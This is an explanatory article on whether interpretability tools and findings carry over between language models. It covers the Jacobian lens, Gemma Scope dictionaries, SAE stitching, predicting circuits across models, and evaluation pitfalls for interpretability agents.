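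One older finding shows why the Jacobian lens can't replace earlier tools. Gurnee had previously studied how a model tracks the length of a line of text in order to break it at the right point. The 2026 study repeated this task with 11 passages. While the model was just continuing a passage, number words were almost absent from the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't change where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked for the count, the numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer. Someone using only the Jacobian lens would probably have missed the line-breaking mechanism.

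The series doesn't give a clean measure of how much work a new model requires, because Anthropic changed its main tool for both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic repeated some of the work because it wanted a better method. A fairer measure would be the work needed to apply one unchanged method to another model.

### Repeating the study on an open model

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports replicating the core claims of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another developer. His report is in the *External commentary* on that paper (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). *J-Space*, a tutorial on the Hugging Face website, also reproduces a small example on an open model.

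Rebuilding the lens itself takes little computation. Nanda found that 10 prompts of 128 tokens seemed to be enough, instead of the original 1,000 prompts. Each prompt needs one backward pass (a calculation of gradients) for every dimension of the residual stream. A model with 5,000 dimensions therefore needs 50,000 backward passes, covering about 6.4 million tokens in total. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 for 10 billion tokens. A backward pass takes more computation per token than running the model, but the lens still needs far less computation than the SAEs.

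Rebuilding the lens doesn't show whether the detailed findings still hold. A model might answer a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne by first identifying France and then looking up its capital. Or it might combine a general direction for French things with one for capital cities, without identifying France as a separate step. In that second case, swapping the France direction and swapping the Paris direction should have similar effects at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which supports the two-step explanation. But on some of the prompts Nanda examined in Qwen, the two swaps were about equally effective.

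So for those prompts, the Qwen results don't rule out the simpler explanation. Nanda believes the main claim, that models store intermediate concepts in a form many later circuits can use, but suspects some finer details may not generalize between models. He also expects the lens to miss concepts that have no single token and to produce false positives. Researchers who apply the lens to a new model therefore still need to test the concepts that matter to them.

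### Dictionaries for each generation of Gemma

SAEs take more compute to train, so it helps if one group trains them and lets everyone else use them. Google DeepMind did this for Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope (2024), which contains more than 400 SAEs. They cover every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Training them took more than 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

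Its successor, Gemma Scope 2 (2025), covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team could draw on its experience of training SAEs at this scale, but it still trained new dictionaries for the new models. It also added transcoders, including some that work across layers. It stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first release. Even with a complete set of dictionaries for the previous generation, the next set took substantial resources. The increase doesn't mean that Gemma 3 is five times as hard to study, because the newer release also covers more kinds of tool.

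Repeating a study can be much easier for researchers who only use the dictionaries. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small study of this kind. Its author first tested three hypotheses on GPT-2 small, then repeated the tests on Gemma 2 9B, using ready-made SAEs for both models. The test set had 241 groups of texts, each expressing one idea in different forms, such as an equation in symbols and in words.

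The main pattern was the same in GPT-2 and Gemma. The features most specific to a group of texts (its specialist features) mostly reflected the texts' form, while the full set of active features grouped texts by topic. Of all the specialist features found in either of two versions of the same topic, on average only 15% appeared in both versions in GPT-2 and 18% in Gemma.

Rerunning the old experiment on the new model would not have been enough. GPT-2 had failed every problem in the original mathematics test, while Gemma solved all of the simpler ones, so neither set of results could show whether a feature's activity predicts success. The new test needed 222 harder problems. Topic grouping appeared at every layer examined in GPT-2 but only at the last one in Gemma. A researcher who chose a layer based on the GPT-2 results could have wrongly concluded that Gemma doesn't group texts by topic.

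The post also reports that a larger share of Gemma's features is active on each text, about 7–38% compared with 1%. This difference is harder to interpret, because the number of active features depends on how developers trained each SAE as well as on the language model.

### Starting from a smaller model's dictionary

Model stitching reduces the cost of training an SAE by starting from one that already exists for a smaller model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues, whose poor results for Bulgarian and Czech steering vectors came up earlier, tested this in their 2025 study. The method has four steps:

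1. Train an SAE on the small model.
2. Fit two linear maps on text that both models have read. One, P, translates the large model's activations into the small model's space, and the other, Q, translates them back.
3. Combine the maps with the SAE, so that it can read and reconstruct the large model's activations.
4. Continue training the combined SAE on the large model.

If W and D are the encoder and decoder of the small model's SAE, the new one starts as

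z = σ(WPh + b)

ĥ = QDz

where h is an activation in the large model and constant terms in the maps and the decoder are left out. The features in z start with the same roles as in the small model, as far as the maps are accurate. Chen and colleagues found that this starting point can make training an SAE on the larger model about 50% cheaper than starting from random values.

The fourth step is necessary partly because the small model has fewer dimensions. If its stream has 1,000 dimensions and the large model's has 2,000, every reconstruction passes through the 1,000-dimensional space. At first, the SAE therefore can't reconstruct anything that varies only in the large model's other dimensions, and further training has to add features for that variation.

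The saving also applies only to training the SAE. Researchers still have to collect activations from the large model, and they can't assume that a feature's old description still holds after further training. If it does, the shared starting point lets them match the old and new features without a separate search. But that match is weaker evidence of universality than a match between two independently trained SAEs, because the second SAE inherited arbitrary details of the first one's solution.

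### Predicting a larger model's circuit

For circuits, the corresponding question is whether the important components of a small model can predict those of a larger one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues tested this in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*. Their method learns a matrix that translates importance scores from one model to the other. Llama-3 1B, for example, has 528 attention heads and MLP blocks, while the 3B model has 700. The steps are:

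1. Score every head and MLP in the small model by its estimated effect on a task. This gives a list of scores, s.
2. Multiply the list by a matrix W to predict a score for every component of the large model.
3. Turn each predicted score into a number m between 0 and 1.
4. Run the large model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted version that changes the information needed for the answer. Set each component to a mixture of its two activations, m · normal + (1 − m) · corrupted.
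5. Adjust W so that this mixture reproduces the large model's normal output, while keeping the average value of m low.

Without the last condition, W could restore every component and reproduce the output perfectly. The method doesn't require a known circuit in the large model. Once researchers have trained W on several tasks, they can score the small model on a new task and multiply the scores by W to get a prediction for the large one.

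To evaluate a prediction, Shao and colleagues keep the highest-ranked components, corrupt the rest, and measure how much of the normal performance remains. They repeat this for circuits of different sizes and take the area under the resulting curve. The table gives averages over up to six tasks: indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions, addition, subtraction and two sets of science questions. The predictions are for tasks the researchers left out when training W. "Direct scoring" means estimating importance in the larger model itself.

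| Smaller and larger model | Direct scoring | Prediction | Untrained random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B and 3B | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3 1B and 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3 3B and 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
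| GPT-2 small and large | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2 medium and large | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The predictions beat direct scoring only for the first pair, mainly because direct scoring did badly on arithmetic there. It scored 0.26 on addition and 0.25 on subtraction, about the same as the random matrix, while the predictions scored 0.51 and 0.49. On the multiple-choice and science questions, direct scoring averaged 0.49 and the predictions 0.44. Shao and colleagues suggest that scoring can give cleaner results in smaller models, which the matrix then carries over. That may be true for arithmetic in this pair, but direct scoring worked much better in Llama-3 8B and in both larger Qwen models.

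Several controls suggest that the matrix captured a real relationship between the models in the first pair. Shuffling the small model's scores or the columns of W usually brought the results close to 0.25, as did matching components by type and relative depth. The matching result suggests that a component's rough position in one model isn't enough to predict which components matter in the other.

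The reported recovery figures make the Qwen results look much stronger than they are. On multiple-choice questions, the best predictions for the three Qwen pairs reached 28–33% of the direct score, but the random matrix reached 22–25%. Measured from that baseline, the predictions recovered only about 6–14% of the possible improvement.

The failure on GPT-2 is surprising because Merullo and colleagues found all the components of the small model's indirect object circuit in GPT-2 medium. On that task, direct scoring in the medium model reached 1.42, which means the components it selected did better than the full model at some sizes. The prediction reached only 0.25, and 0.22 when the researchers had trained the matrix on the task itself. A circuit can therefore recur in a larger model even when this method can't predict which components belong to it.

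Some of the tasks left out of training were also similar to the ones included. The test on addition, for example, used a matrix trained on subtraction. Both models in each main pair came from the same family, so the study doesn't show whether a circuit in Llama could predict one in Qwen.

The method can save work only if researchers use it repeatedly. Training W requires many runs of the large model, and used about 31,000 to 65,000 training examples when one task was left out. After that, predicting the circuit for another task takes little compute. For a single task, it is better to score the large model directly. Either way, the result is a list of important components, and researchers still have to find out what they do.

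### Can AI agents do the repeated work?

AI agents might take over that last part. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to explain components of six published circuits, three in GPT-2 small and one each in GPT-2 medium, Pythia-160M and LLaMA-7B. They told the agent which components belonged to each circuit, so it didn't have to find them.

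For each component, the agent could see which tokens a head attended to, translate activations into likely output words, and replace activations with those from another prompt. It proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments, looked at the results and tried again. In the indirect object task, for example, it wrote a prompt in which one person talked to another, to test whether a head responded specifically to giving. It averaged 14 tool calls per component. A second model, GPT-5, then judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones.

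The agent did fairly well but usually didn't match the published explanations completely. A simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one step, did about as well. So either the agent's extra experiments added little, or the comparison with published answers couldn't detect what they added.

The agreement with published work is weak evidence of discovery because Claude could already recall some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the indirect object circuit without giving it any results, it listed the heads in each group by layer and number, and described what each group does. It had not mentioned recognizing the task during the analysis. For other circuits, such as the one that tracks which object is in which box, it could guess a similar algorithm from the task alone.

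To test how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Performance changed little until the shuffled results made up about 70% of the mixture, and then fell sharply. If Claude had only been reciting the paper, the shuffled results shouldn't have affected its performance. With fewer shuffled results, it might have relied on memory or still have seen the pattern in the data.

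The published answers aren't always reliable either. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Scoring the agent against the published label would penalize it for noticing this.

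Remembering an older circuit gives the agent a sensible hypothesis about a new model, but it can be hard to tell whether the agent tested it. A good test would use a model in which a familiar component has changed its role and nobody has yet published the result. The negative name mover heads illustrate such a change in role. They lower one name's score in GPT-2 small and a different name's score in GPT-2 medium, so an agent that merely repeated the description from GPT-2 small would get GPT-2 medium wrong.

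Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require a published grouping of heads. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They exchange the weights that determine where the heads attend, then separately those that determine what the heads copy, and average the two effects to get a distance between the heads. In four of the five circuits they tested, groupings that scored better on this measure tended to agree more with the published groupings. The exception was the circuit in Pythia-160M. The check could help researchers evaluate an agent's groups of heads in a new model, but it doesn't test whether the agent has described those groups correctly.

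Automation has worked best so far where researchers already knew what to look for, as Chughtai and colleagues did with their group networks. An agent that repeats known analyses on new models would have to find the components, explain them, and show that its explanation makes correct predictions on new prompts. Automated searches can miss the known heads, as one of Seth and colleagues' searches did in GPT-2 small.

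### Which models researchers can study

Most of the evidence on transfer comes from models of up to about 70 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. The 110-pair study of directions covered models up to Qwen2.5-72B, and the circuit predictions covered models only up to 8 billion parameters. A few studies included larger models, such as Vitenko's test on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of which are used for each token.

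Most frontier models of 2026 have private weights, so outsiders can't use even a tool that needs little compute, such as the Jacobian lens, on them. Nanda's replication independently supports the method and its main claims, but it can't check the results reported for Claude, because only people with access to Claude's activations can repeat those experiments.

Researchers inside the companies can do this work, and Nanda writes that he wants to use the lens on Google's Gemini models. But their analyses can still lag behind releases. Gurnee and colleagues did most of their experiments on Sonnet 4.5, which was about nine months old when their study appeared. They repeated the key results on two other models of the same generation and used the newer Opus 4.6 for only some of the analyses.
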